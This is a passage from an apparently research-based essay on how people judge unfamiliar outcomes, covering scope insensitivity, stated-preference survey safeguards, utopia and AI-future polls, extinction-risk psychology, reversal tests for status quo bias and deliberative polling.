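The weight λ is close to 1 for someone who trusts their impression and close to 0 for someone who has little idea. Suppose m is 50 and two outcomes give impressions of 20 and 80. The estimates are 23 and 77 when λ is 0.9, but 47 and 53 when λ is 0.1. At the lower weight, an evaluator appears almost indifferent to a difference they would care about greatly if they understood it.

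In the same model, people can often tell which of two things is better even when they can't say how much either is worth. Someone may have no idea what to pay for ten packets of pasta, but once they have named a price, they know that eleven should cost more. Their later answers are therefore consistent with their first, even if the first was arbitrary.

Arbitrary answers can therefore pass a test of consistency, just as repeated mistakes can. An evaluator who rates twenty versions of the low-jealousy society in one sitting may choose the first rating almost at random and still rank the versions sensibly, giving better ratings to those with fewer assaults. A retest a month later may agree too if the same example appears in the instructions. Researchers can detect the problem only by varying the anchor between evaluators. As with affective forecasts, a correct ranking is enough to choose the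 better of two plans, but not to decide whether either is good enough to carry out.

### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay for nets over oil ponds to save migrating birds from drowning. Different groups read that the nets would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year. Their average offers were $80, $78 and $88. Psychologists call this scope insensitivity, which means valuing an outcome about equally whatever its size.

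Economists summarize the response to size as an elasticity. If people paid in proportion to the number of birds, it would be 1, and if they ignored the number, it would be 0. In this survey it was

ln(88/80) / ln(200,000/2,000) ≈ 0.02

One explanation is that people pictured a single bird soaked in oil and paid according to how bad it made them feel. Hsee and Rottenstreich (2004), in *Music, pandas, and muggers*, distinguish valuing by feeling from valuing by calculation, and argue that descriptions which arouse emotion encourage people to rely on feeling and neglect size. A film about one assault victim could therefore help an evaluator understand what an assault is like but make the number of victims count for less. *When Is More Better* (2005) adds that people also neglect size when it is hard to evaluate and when they judge each option separately. All three causes were present in the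 bird survey, since it was about dying animals, few people know how many migrating birds there are, and each group saw only one number.

The economist Richard Carson, who has long defended such surveys, replied that the bird study was poor. The researchers had interviewed shoppers in malls and told them that the birds made up "much less than 1%," "less than 1%" or "about 2%" of the population. Someone who cared about the survival of the species could reasonably have treated all three as small. In a 1997 review, Carson found that well-designed surveys usually showed sensitivity to size.

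His critics answer that a survey passes this test if people pay detectably more for a larger benefit, even if they pay far too little more. They prefer an adding-up test. If A and B are two parts of a cleanup, then

value of A and B together = value of A + value of B to someone who has already paid for A

In 2015, Desvousges, Kristy Mathews and Kenneth Train applied the adding-up test to a survey about river and lake quality that had passed the ordinary scope test. They found that the values people gave for the parts added up to far more than the value they gave for the whole. Defenders of surveys object that the adding-up test is hard to carry out fairly, because respondents valuing a second improvement must believe that they already have the first and have paid for it. They also argue that economic theory does not require people to pay in proportion to size, since a second restored lake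 may be worth less than the first and income limits how much people can pay.

Those replies are fairly convincing for lakes but less so for assaults, because being the thousandth victim is no better than being the first. Evaluators also don't have to pay for the outcomes they rate, so a limited income cannot explain why their ratings ignore the number of victims.

Attempts to make donors more sensitive to numbers have had little success. In unit asking, which Hsee and colleagues introduced in 2013, people first say how much they would give to help one child and then how much they would give to help a whole group. Maximilian Maier, Lucius Caviola and colleagues tested this method in four studies with about 2,000 people, published in 2023, along with a version that increased the number of people in need step by step. Both methods produced a one-off increase in donations, but people did not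 give more when the group was larger. That might satisfy a charity, but valuing everything more highly does not help an evaluator tell a large benefit from a small one.

### Safeguards from stated-preference research

Stated-preference surveys ask people to value things that have no market price, such as an unspoiled coast. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration asked a panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow whether courts could rely on such surveys. In 1993, the panel cautiously concluded that they could if researchers followed strict rules. Interviewers should ask people to vote for or against a program at a stated cost instead of asking them to name a price, remind them of their budget and of similar undamaged places, and check that they understood and believed the description. Researchers should test the effect of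 any photographs beforehand. The panel would treat a survey as unreliable if its answers did not vary adequately with the size of the damage.

Robert Johnston, Kevin Boyle and colleagues updated this advice in *Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies* (2017). They rely less on any single test. They recommend that researchers develop the wording through focus groups and interviews, and judge a survey by several kinds of evidence, including sensitivity to size.

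A scope test is easy to add, because researchers only have to give different groups different numbers. It can expose answers that ignore size, but it doesn't correct them. The experiments with exam scores and CD players suggest that reference points and joint evaluation can correct them, but someone has to choose the comparison. An assault rate of 90 looks excellent beside a rate of 300 and poor beside a rate of 40. The width of a range matters too. Hsee and colleagues expect two applicants who scored 590 and 610 to seem further apart if scores run from 550 to 650 than if they run from 400 to 800. Researchers can vary these comparisons between groups, as with wordings, and report how much the verdict changes.

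The 2017 guidance also stresses that questions should be consequential, meaning people believe their answers might affect what happens and what they pay. Christian Vossler, Maurice Doyon and Daniel Rondeau tested this in a 2012 field experiment that compared binding payments with decisions that had no direct financial consequences. They concluded that people can answer truthfully without a binding payment if they think their answers have more than a weak chance of influencing policy.

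This safeguard helps most when people know what they want but might misreport it or answer without thinking. It cannot give them knowledge they lack. Maniadis found that paying people for their answers had no discernible effect on anchoring. Researchers asking about a society that nobody has built could make the question seem consequential only by exaggerating the evaluator's influence. However, a developer training an AI system could honestly tell the system's overseers that their judgments matter.

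### One outcome in eight versions

Researchers could combine several of these checks in one experiment. Suppose a country has 40,000 serious assaults by partners each year, and people becoming less jealous would prevent either 2,000 or 20,000 of them. Evaluators say how many additional serious road injuries a year would exactly cancel out that benefit. They can give any number, so their income doesn't limit their answers.

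For the smaller benefit, the four wordings are:

- **Prevented:** "Of 40,000 assaults a year, the change would prevent 2,000."
- **Remaining:** "Of 40,000 assaults a year, 38,000 would still happen."
- **Prevented first:** "The change would prevent 2,000 of 40,000 assaults a year, and 38,000 would still happen."
- **Remaining first:** "Of 40,000 assaults a year, 38,000 would still happen, and the change would prevent 2,000."

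The versions for the larger benefit use the same sentences, with 20,000 prevented and 20,000 remaining. Researchers randomly assign 1,600 evaluators to the eight versions, 200 to each. The table lists invented median answers for the four wordings, in the order above.

| What affects the answers | 2,000 prevented | 20,000 prevented |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size only | 1,500; 1,450; 1,550; 1,500 | 15,000; 14,500; 15,500; 15,000 |
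| Wording only | 3,000; 800; 1,600; 1,400 | 3,100; 850; 1,600; 1,500 |
| Size and wording | 3,000; 800; 1,600; 1,400 | 30,000; 8,000; 16,000; 14,000 |
| Neither | 1,500; 1,450; 1,550; 1,500 | 1,600; 1,500; 1,550; 1,600 |

If answers change with the size of the outcome but not with the wording, evaluators have understood the number and the wording has not misled them. They could still all make the same mistake, such as picturing a slap when the figures refer to broken bones.

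If only wording affects the answers, the researchers have measured little besides the effect of their wording. If the size of the benefit also affects them, evaluators can still tell a larger benefit from a smaller one, but nobody should use their answers to decide how many road injuries the smaller benefit is worth. Researchers should then report the whole range, from 800 to 3,000. Averaging answers across wordings would hide the problem, and answers to the two complete versions need not fall in the middle. When Gaines gave people both the deaths and the lives saved, they chose the certain option slightly more often than with either figure alone.

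Answers that change with neither the wording nor the number of assaults are the easiest to mistake for reliable ones. They would probably also stay the same on a retest, but evaluators may be reacting to the idea of assault without using the number. To find out, researchers can show each evaluator the other number afterward and ask whether they want to change their first answer. Many evaluators whose two answers now differ tenfold probably lacked a comparison before. Some may only have guessed that the number was supposed to matter, so researchers should ask them why they changed their minds.

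The experiment also needs a check for anchoring. Before evaluators give their own figure, researchers could ask them whether 500 or 5,000 road injuries, chosen at random for each evaluator, would be too many. If those who saw 5,000 gave answers three times as high as the others did for both sizes of benefit, each group would still value the larger benefit at ten times the smaller one, but the researchers would not know how many road injuries either benefit was worth.

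## How people judge whole unfamiliar futures

Judging a whole future is harder than judging an assault rate, because the evaluator has to combine all the details of a description into one judgment and guess at what the description leaves out. Only a few researchers have asked people to do this. Their results suggest that people readily agree on features that would improve the world but seldom love a complete world built from those features.

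### Why complete utopias score badly

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, collected descriptions of utopias from existing books, wrote some himself, and had several hundred people rate them online. *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly* reports that no description averaged as high as 4 on a five-point scale. Single properties scored higher. *Visualizing Utopia* reports scores of at least 4.5 for "no one goes hungry," "there is no violent conflict" and "there is no discrimination by race or gender."

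The survey was informal, its respondents identified overwhelmingly with the political left, and some of the low scores may reflect unappealing writing. According to *What if AI development goes well*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, respondents were choosing the utopias they would most like to live in. This differs from judging which society is best, since people can admire a society without wanting to live in it.

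In the highest-scoring utopia, people may do anything that doesn't interfere with someone else's life, and technology has made everyone rich. Karnofsky had not expected left-leaning respondents to prefer it. But the description also states that everyone "feels happy, wealthy, and fulfilled," so evaluators had much less to judge for themselves. A version without happiness, wealth or fulfillment still came third.

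Karnofsky thinks detailed utopias tend to sound dull, homogeneous and alien. They sound dull because they remove the conflicts and challenges that give people something to hope for and joke about. They sound homogeneous because a writer can describe only a few ways of life, so readers imagine everyone living in one of them. They sound alien because they lack things people value about their present lives but cannot easily name.

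Karnofsky's example is a summary of *Walden Two*, B. F. Skinner's 1948 novel about a community whose members work four hours a day and spend the rest on music, chess and tennis. Each sentence on its own describes an improvement for most people. Yet when he pictures the place, he sees fake smiles and feels "a vague, ominous pressure not to complain." The summary mentions neither, so he added them, like the evaluator who assumed that the government drugs the low-jealousy society.

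A writer can avoid this by describing a utopia abstractly. In Robert Nozick's utopia, for example, people form whatever communities they like and leave when they want to. Readers can then imagine keeping what they enjoy about their lives, but Karnofsky doesn't find such a world compelling because it is too hard to picture.

There is also a simpler explanation for the gap between properties and complete descriptions. Suppose a utopia has ten features and each appeals to 90% of people, independently of the others. The share who like all ten is

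0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

so about two-thirds of readers would find something to dislike, even if nothing about the utopia were dull or alien. "No one goes hungry" has no such problem. It adds one thing that nearly everybody wants, and readers presumably assume that the rest of the world stays as it is.

Separating these explanations would require descriptions that differ in only one respect, and Karnofsky has written a pair that comes close. In one world, nobody has to work for food or medical care, and many people make elaborate art and games, but they still compete, envy each other and mock each other's tastes. The other world is similar except that nearly everyone has become much calmer, so they suffer less when they fail and feel far less jealousy. Karnofsky thinks the calmer world sounds a little more dull, homogeneous and alien. That is one person's impression, but researchers could test it by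 showing each world to half of a sample. Any difference in ratings would come from the calmness and whatever readers infer from it, since both worlds have the same strange art.

When people rate a society low because it seems strange, the rating is weak evidence that the society is bad. Karnofsky suspects that most people living 1,000 years ago would have thought a description of today's world horrible. A commenter on the forum post imagines explaining a modern democracy to someone from medieval Europe, who would ask how it kept order without a divinely chosen ruler and why God had not punished its moneylending with floods or plagues. Those questions rest on mistaken predictions, and correcting them might change the listener's verdict, but the listener might also understand modern life well and still think it godless.

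### What respondents add to a described AI future

Recent polls about AI show how much detail respondents fill in for themselves. *My hobby running deranged surveys*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes polls that began in early 2025, with 200 to 500 Americans answering each question. Respondents to one poll considered a world in which everyone could work on whatever they wanted, for as long as they wanted, and still live well, while robots did everything else. Only 51% thought this would be better, and 25% were opposed.

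The post's writer suspected that the robots had reminded people of losing their jobs, so in a second version goods appeared by magic, without being taken from anyone. Support fell to 38%, and the change meant to remove one objection seems to have created another. In a third version, everyone earned ten times as much after inflation, and 39% were in favor. These are three different outcomes, so the results do not show a pure framing effect.

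Readers of the post suggested several reasons. People may distrust anything that sounds too good to be true, or say no to whatever they believe is impossible. One commenter's first thought about the tenfold incomes was that nothing would change if everyone had more money, although the question had ruled out inflation. Another accepted that people would have the leisure but predicted that most would spend it on their phones.

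Filling a gap in the description of a future does not always change how people judge it. When asked whether they would live forever in perfect health, with the option of changing their minds, 66% of people said yes and 14% said no. Those with doubts often mentioned overpopulation and inequality, but the results were almost the same in a version where both problems had been solved. The writer who posted these results guesses that the real objection is a general feeling. A commenter points out that people were deciding about their own lives, so overpopulation may never have affected their answers. In either case, the reasons evaluators give may not be what led to their judgments, so a designer who fixes every defect they mention may not change anyone's mind.

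The polling firm Blue Rose Research asked 12,000 Americans to imagine a world where robots and AI do almost all paid work. In *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*, Bharat Ramamurti, a former White House economic adviser, reports that younger people and nonvoters were the most likely to welcome the freedom to pursue their interests, but fewer than 30% of even these groups did. He concludes that Americans value the dignity and purpose of a job. Some surely do, but Blue Rose also asked who should own the robots and how the government should support people without jobs, so the imagined world did not settle either matter. A respondent who expected to be poor in that world could have rejected it without caring about the dignity of work.

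| Future | Settled by the description | Left to the respondent | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robots do unwanted work | Everyone lives well and chooses their work | What people would do all day | 51% in favor |
| Goods appear by magic | Nobody loses anything | How this could be possible | 38% in favor |
| Incomes rise tenfold | People can buy more | Whether they would be happier | 39% in favor |
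| Almost no paid work | Robots and AI do it | Who owns them and how people get money | Under 30% welcomed the freedom, even in the keenest groups |
| Superintelligent AI | AI surpasses humans | Whether it is safe and who controls it | 6% thought building it a good idea |

The last row, also from the LessWrong post, differs from the others because respondents were judging an action whose results were uncertain. Seventy-five percent thought that building superintelligent AI would be a bad idea, but someone who would love to live alongside a benevolent superintelligence could give that answer because they expect a dangerous one.

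No description of a future can cover every detail, but researchers can fill in one missing detail at a time for some respondents and not others. For example, half of the questionnaires about a world without paid work could say that everyone is guaranteed a good income. If approval is much higher in that half, many of the objections in the other half were probably predictions of poverty. If approval is about the same, and respondents believed the guarantee, the case for Ramamurti's interpretation is stronger.

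### Reminding people about the long-term future

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills nearly everyone and a war that kills everyone. He thought that the second war was far worse than the first because it would also destroy humanity's future, but he expected most people to disagree. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested this prediction with a slightly different set of outcomes:

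- **A:** There is no catastrophe.
- **B:** A catastrophe kills 80% of the world's population.
- **C:** A catastrophe kills 100% of the world's population.

Participants who ranked A best and C worst then said whether the difference between A and B or between B and C was greater. Far more people die in the step from A to B, so someone who thinks the step from B to C is worse must be counting something besides the deaths. Schubert and colleagues describe such people as finding extinction uniquely bad. Different groups read different versions.

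| Version | UK: found extinction uniquely bad | US: found extinction uniquely bad |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder to consider long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants have a very good future | 77% | 67% |

The British study had 1,251 participants and the American one 855. All differences from the original version were significant except the one for sterility in the US. Among Oxford students, the share was 37% with the original version and 77% with the very good future. Among people who considered reducing such risks the most important cause, it was 86% and 95%.

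The percentages leave out participants who did not rank A best and C worst, including 22% of the British group that read the reminder. Counting them as not finding extinction uniquely bad gives British figures of 19% for the original version, 39% for the reminder and 67% for the good future, so the exclusions do not explain the effect.

The version with a very good future changes the facts, so people should answer differently. It also describes this future as better than today "in every conceivable way," so people don't have to judge for themselves whether it is good. The result shows what people conclude once they accept that a future would be good, but not that they could recognize a good future from a description, as Karnofsky's respondents had to.

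The reminder is harder to interpret. Participants read that humanity could recover from B and have a long future, but that nobody would be left after C. Most could have worked this out themselves. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people otherwise neglect the long-term consequences. They also found that participants who did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers, were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. This is suggestive, but people who do well on such puzzles may differ from others in many ways. The reminder also had "the long-term consequences" in bold type, so participants could probably tell what the researchers considered important.

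A further experiment could help separate the two explanations. One group would get no reminder, another the reminder about the future, a third a reminder about the people who would die and the families who would lose them, and a fourth both reminders. If people had simply forgotten the future, the group with both reminders should answer like the group reminded only of the future, since everyone was already thinking about the deaths. If the reminder about the deaths canceled the effect of the reminder about the future, the answers would depend on what the researchers had emphasized.

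Half of the British participants who read the reminder and were asked to compare the differences still thought that the step from A to B was worse. They may not have overlooked anything, because some moral views give little or no weight to the happiness of people who will never exist. Reminding someone who holds such a view that those people will not exist should not change their mind.

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) also asked how much priority society should give to reducing extinction risk, but they did not repeat the reminder. Between 66% and 70% of their American and Chinese samples thought extinction within about a century would be bad, somewhat fewer than the 78% of Americans in the 2019 paper. As with the music dictionaries, people judged differently when they had something to compare. When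 185 Americans considered extinction alone, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. Another 251 ranked reducing the risk against seven other issues, and on average it came sixth, behind law and order.

In another of their experiments, half of 1,000 participants first considered a disaster that would kill everyone in a city of one million. They said how likely it would have to be before preventing it became the top priority, then answered the same question about human extinction. Thinking about the city lowered the median likelihood they required for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but it did not significantly change how they would divide resources between extinction and issues such as healthcare. A short course on multiplying a disaster's probability by its size did not change those priorities either. A prompt can therefore change one answer without changing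 a closely related judgment, so researchers who believe that a reminder has corrected neglect should check whether it also changes what people would spend on prevention.

### The experience machine in reverse

Reminders and fuller descriptions cannot help much if evaluators simply prefer the life they already have. Philosophers have argued about this possibility mostly in connection with Nozick's experience machine. Nozick used the machine to argue against hedonism, the view that only the way a life feels makes it good for the person living it. If hedonism were true, people would lose nothing by plugging into a machine that gave them better experiences than reality could. Most people think they would lose something, so they must care about more than experience. Nozick suggested that they want to actually do things, to be a certain kind of person, and to be in contact with reality.

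In 2010, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the story. He asked students to imagine learning that their whole life had been a simulation that someone had plugged them into by mistake. They could return to reality or stay, with no memory of the conversation. When told that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, 87% said they would stay, compared with 46% when told nothing about their real life and 50% when told that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

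The prison version shows only that most people would not choose reality no matter what their life there was like. The version with no information is more useful. In the Weijers study described earlier, 84% refused to enter the machine. If they refused only because they valued reality, about 84% should also leave the machine in De Brigard's version, whereas if they refused only to keep the life they knew, about 84% should stay. De Brigard's 46% lies between these predictions, so both motives may matter. The comparison is rough, since the studies used different people and stories and De Brigard's groups were small. Staying is also not always a bias, because leaving means giving up every relationship the person remembers for a life they know nothing about.

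Weijers's other finding, that about a third of those who refused had rejected part of the story, weakens Nozick's argument but doesn't defeat it. If everyone who chose the machine accepted the whole story, excluding the participants who rejected part of it would still leave about 78% refusing. Weijers also wrote a version in which participants choose for a stranger who has already spent half of their life in the machine without knowing it. This version removes both the participant's own fears and any obvious status quo, and the choices were much more evenly split.

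In 2018, Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found that 29% of people would use Nozick's experience machine, but 53% would take a pill that gave them similarly pleasant experiences. A pill is less frightening than wires in one's brain, but people may also have imagined taking it and then going to work as usual, which would preserve much of the contact with reality that Nozick thought they wanted. Making a scenario less strange can change the outcome people are judging.

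### Two reversal tests for the low-jealousy society

Status quo bias is an unjustified preference for something because it is the way things already are. In 2006, Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed two tests for it while writing about raising human intelligence. The tests suit any outcome that differs from the present mainly in the amount of something.

The first, the reversal test, is for someone who thinks that changing a quantity in one direction would be bad. That person then considers whether changing it in the opposite direction would be good. If they think that would be bad too, they have to explain why the present amount is about right. Without a good explanation, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

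An evaluator who thinks the low-jealousy society is worse than ours because people there feel too little can be asked whether our society would improve if everyone felt twice as much jealousy, grief and disappointment. Answering yes would at least be consistent, but most evaluators would probably say no and would then have to defend today's level. They might argue that someone who hardly grieves cannot have loved very much and that someone who grieves too much cannot look after their children. That is a reason to want some grief, but it doesn't show that people now feel the right amount.

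They could also argue that evolution has set our emotions at a sensible level. Bostrom and Ord answer the same argument about intelligence by saying that evolution favors reproduction, which is different from living well, and that conditions have changed since our ancestors' time. Jealousy, for example, may once have helped people keep a mate without making either partner happy.

The test works better when the evaluator considers each emotion separately, because a single verdict of "worse" would hide differences in how well they can defend each one. For example, someone may have a good argument for a long period of mourning but none for the amount of jealousy in an ordinary marriage.

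The double reversal test adds a story in which keeping things as they are requires an intervention. Suppose jealousy averages 50 on some scale.

1. A chemical gets into the water supply and will raise jealousy to 80. A safe treatment would permanently lower it by 30, keeping it at 50. Should people take the treatment?
2. Years later, the chemical is about to disappear. Because the treatment is permanent, jealousy will fall to 20. Should people take a second treatment to bring it back up to 50?

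An evaluator who says yes to the first question and no to the second has accepted a society with less jealousy when they could have kept the present level. Bostrom and Ord would count this as a strong initial reason to think that lowering jealousy would be good even without the chemical. The evaluator might refuse only because they dislike having a second treatment, so the description should make it cheap and painless. An evaluator who would take both treatments wants to keep jealousy at 50 even when that requires intervention. The test gives no reason to suspect that this person is biased toward whatever happens by default, but they may still be wrong about what life at 20 would be like.

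One objection to both tests is that change is disruptive. A marriage might go badly for years if one partner lost all jealousy before the other did, and people would have to rebuild customs that depend on jealousy. Bostrom and Ord accept that such disruption can justify keeping things as they are, although temporary disruption has to be weighed against benefits that could last for generations. The double test reduces the problem because staying at 50 also requires people to change something. Disruption matters when deciding whether our society should become less jealous, but not when judging whether the low-jealousy society, already running smoothly, is better than ours.

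Attachment is a harder objection. G. A. Cohen argued in 2011 that people can have good reason to keep an existing valuable thing rather than replace it with something somewhat more valuable. Parents would not exchange their child for a slightly happier one, and this isn't a reasoning error. Jacob Nebel argued in 2015 that some preferences for the status quo are rational for this kind of reason. If so, an evaluator could fail the reversal test because they are attached to human love as it is now, including its jealousy and long grief.

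However, someone from the low-jealousy society could be as attached to their form of love as we are to ours. Both of us could reasonably want to keep what we have, so neither attachment shows which society is better. Researchers should ask evaluators separately which society is better, whether ours should change to resemble the other, and whether they would want to live there. A widow might think the low-jealousy society is better and still not want to stop missing her husband after two weeks.

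## Judgments after information, time and discussion

Most of the evaluators described so far answered alone, within minutes, after reading a paragraph or two. A considered judgment is one a person gives after receiving information, having time to think and, usually, discussing the matter with others. Many people can spend a weekend on a question, though nobody can become the fully informed evaluator Brandt and Railton imagined.

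Luskin, Sood and colleagues, in *Deliberative Distortions?*, define what it would mean for this to improve a judgment. They place an attitude, A, on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose that each person also has a "full-consideration" attitude, A*, which they would hold after unlimited information and thought. Then

appropriateness = 1 − |A − A*|

Moving from 0.6 to 0.8 improves someone's judgment if their A* is 0.9 and worsens it if their A* is 0.5. As Luskin and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can observe A*, so researchers cannot tell from a change of mind whether the judgment improved. They can only look for indirect signs of improvement or try the same procedure on questions with known answers.

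### A weekend in Dallas

Deliberative Polling, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, is the best-studied way of producing considered judgments. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, describe how it works:

1. Pollsters survey a random sample of the public.
2. Participants receive a briefing that sets out arguments for and against each proposal. Advisers with opposing views check it beforehand.
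3. Participants meet, usually for a weekend. They discuss the proposals in small groups, to which the organizers assign them at random, and put the groups' questions to experts who disagree with one another.
4. They answer the original questionnaire again in private. Nobody asks the groups to reach agreement.
5. Where possible, a control group answers both questionnaires without the briefing or the meeting.

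In September 2019, 523 registered voters from across the United States met in Dallas to discuss 47 proposals on five issues in groups of about 13. Republicans and Democrats had been sharply divided over 26 of the proposals, and by the end of the weekend their average positions had moved significantly closer on 20 of them. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) report that some of these shifts were as large as 40 percentage points, while the 844 people in the control group hardly changed their views.

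They asked the participants again ten months later. The table combines answers to the 26 divisive proposals on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative).

| Issue | Before | End of the weekend | Ten months later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| All five issues | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

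Most of the change had disappeared, and the rest could no longer be distinguished from changes in the control group. But a year after the weekend, participants still differed from the control group in how they intended to vote, and then in how they voted. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to greater political engagement.

They argue that the fading doesn't matter if the aim is to advise a government, because the useful answer is the one people give while the arguments are fresh. That is a reasonable defense, but it assumes that the answer in Dallas was better than the one participants gave after going home to their usual friends and news sources in the middle of a bitter election campaign. Researchers could test part of this assumption by sending participants the briefing again after ten months. Participants who returned to their Dallas positions had probably just forgotten the arguments.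 Those who didn't may have rejected the arguments since, or may have been persuaded in Dallas only by the people around them.

### Separating the ingredients

The Dallas participants received information, time and discussion together, so we cannot tell which of the three changed their minds. Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues (2020), in *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse*, came closer to separating the effects. Tanzania had discovered natural gas worth roughly fifteen times its annual GDP, and the researchers asked 2,001 people what the country should do with it. They showed a random subset a half-hour video about the options. They also invited 401 of those viewers to two days of discussion in Dar es Salaam, and 370 came. Interviewers phoned everyone some weeks later.

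The video alone raised scores on a quiz about the gas but had no detectable effect on opinions. People who were also invited to the discussions became more supportive of selling gas abroad and of spending the income on health and education, and less supportive of handing out cash, each by about 0.3 standard deviations. The discussions also gave people two more days to think and a chance to question experts, so the difference between the groups is not due to talking alone.

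Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues (2010), in *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, used a different design in New Haven, Connecticut. Half the participants discussed sharing tax revenue between towns and then an airport expansion, while the other half discussed the airport first. Halfway through, everybody had received the same invitation and briefing, but each half had discussed only one issue. According to J-PAL's *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States*, the discussions caused most of the change in opinion on revenue sharing. They had less effect on views of the airport, probably because people had already heard and talked about it a lot.

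In other Deliberative Polls, opinions also changed more on less prominent issues. Discussion would therefore probably change judgments of the low-jealousy society substantially. Evaluators might change their minds because they have most to learn about an unfamiliar outcome, or because they have no settled view to help them resist a bad argument.

Time to think can change people's judgments even without discussion. In a study published in 2007, Joseph Cook, Dale Whittington and colleagues asked people in Hue, Vietnam, how much they would pay for cholera and typhoid vaccines. Those who could think about it overnight offered less than the others and made fewer contradictory choices. However, their answers were not necessarily closer to what the vaccines were worth to them.

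### Slanted briefings and shared mistakes

If discussion changes the views of people who know little about an issue, whoever writes the briefing might determine the direction of the change. The Tanzanian results are evidence against the simplest version of this worry, in which participants just adopt expert opinion. Economists have traditionally advised countries to save most of their income from gas, but participants still strongly favored spending it after considering the case for saving. They did move toward the economists' view on exports, so they were not ignoring expert opinion.

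No second group of Tanzanians saw a video with a different slant, so the experiment cannot show how much the choice of facts and options mattered. Advisers who disagree will object to each other's bias, but they may all overlook the same thing. For example, both admirers and critics of the low-jealousy society might approve a briefing that leaves out how children there get on with their brothers and sisters.

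Group pressure is easier to study, and Luskin and colleagues looked for it in 372 small groups from 21 Deliberative Polls, which gave them 2,601 group-issue pairs. Members' views became more alike in about 60% of cases, but usually only slightly. Groups moved toward the nearer extreme in 45% of cases, less often than chance would suggest, and showed no general tendency to adopt the views of men or of richer or better-educated members. Fixed opinions don't explain these results, since the average participant moved by 0.2 on the scale from 0 to 1. The researchers in Tanzania assigned moderators at random and found that groups did not drift toward the opinion of their moderator or of the initial majority.

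These results are reassuring about pressure, but they provide little evidence about shared mistakes. If everyone's A* were 0.9 and every group moved from 0.7 to 0.6, Luskin and colleagues would record moderation, even though everyone's judgment had got worse. Fishkin also co-authored all the Deliberative Polling studies described here, so more studies by researchers with no stake in the method would be useful.

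Groups in other settings do worse. In "hidden profile" experiments, each member of a group knows something the others don't, and the group can find the best option only by combining what its members know. Groups tend to discuss what everyone already knew. In a 2012 meta-analysis, Li Lu and colleagues found that such groups were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups in which everyone had all the information. Giving everyone the same briefing avoids that problem for the facts it covers, but people still have to volunteer what they know from their own lives. A widow in a group discussing the low-jealousy society may know more about grief than the briefing covers, and a good moderator would ask her about it.

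### Discussing a price

Economists have used discussion to help people value unfamiliar environmental goods, a method called deliberative monetary valuation. In a 2002 study of wild goose conservation in Scotland, Douglas Macmillan and colleagues compared ordinary interviews with small group meetings they called a market stall. Participants in the meetings learned about the geese, asked questions and discussed the cost. They could then consult their families at home before giving a final figure about a week later. They offered to pay much less than people who had answered in a single interview.

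The lower figure may well be more realistic, because people tend to promise more in surveys than they would really pay. But discussion can also raise the amount people choose. David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Daniel Kahneman had more than 3,000 people serve on about 500 mock juries and decide how much a company should pay in punitive damages. The juries systematically awarded more than their median member had favored beforehand. The researchers suggest that arguments for a higher award are more persuasive, perhaps because few people want to speak up for a company that has hurt someone.

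The jurors had to agree on a sum, whereas participants in the goose study answered individually. Luskin and colleagues think that requiring a joint decision encourages conformity, so researchers should probably collect prices privately even after a discussion. They should also vary the first price that each group hears. If a moderator mentions £50, the group may spend the discussion justifying answers close to £50.

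### Discussion on questions with known answers

Scientists who need estimates before data are available have developed procedures for producing estimates that they can later check for accuracy. One is the IDEA protocol, short for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Each participant researches a question and privately gives the lowest and highest plausible values and a best guess. The group then sees everyone's answers without names, discusses the reasons for them and resolves any differences in how people read the question. Participants privately give a second set of estimates, and the researchers average them.

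Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, asked 76 people to predict 14 measurements on the Great Barrier Reef, such as how many days the water would be warmer than 28°C. Of the 58 who completed both rounds, 44 changed at least one best guess, and 36 of those became more accurate overall. The groups' ranges were supposed to contain the true value 80% of the time. They did so 69% of the time before discussion and 77% afterward. Most of the improvements were small. Participants who rated themselves as specialists were no more accurate than the others, so picking the most confident person would not have produced better predictions.

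In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, Wintle, Smith and colleagues (2023) had 25 people, mostly young psychologists, estimate the probability that each of 25 published findings had held up when other scientists repeated the study. They scored the estimates with the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (estimated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the finding held up and 0 if it did not, and lower scores are better. Before discussion, individual scores ranged from about 0.13 to 0.25. Discussion reduced the average score by 0.03, a modest but statistically clear improvement. Of the 625 estimates, 250 stayed the same, 254 improved and 121 got worse, so about a third of the changes were for the worse.

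These studies offer the clearest evidence that discussion can make judgments more accurate rather than just change them. They don't show how much of the gain came from the discussion, because everyone who revised an estimate had also had more time and seen the others' answers. Averaging also helped before any discussion, since the groups' first-round averages in the reef study were more accurate than the typical member's estimates.

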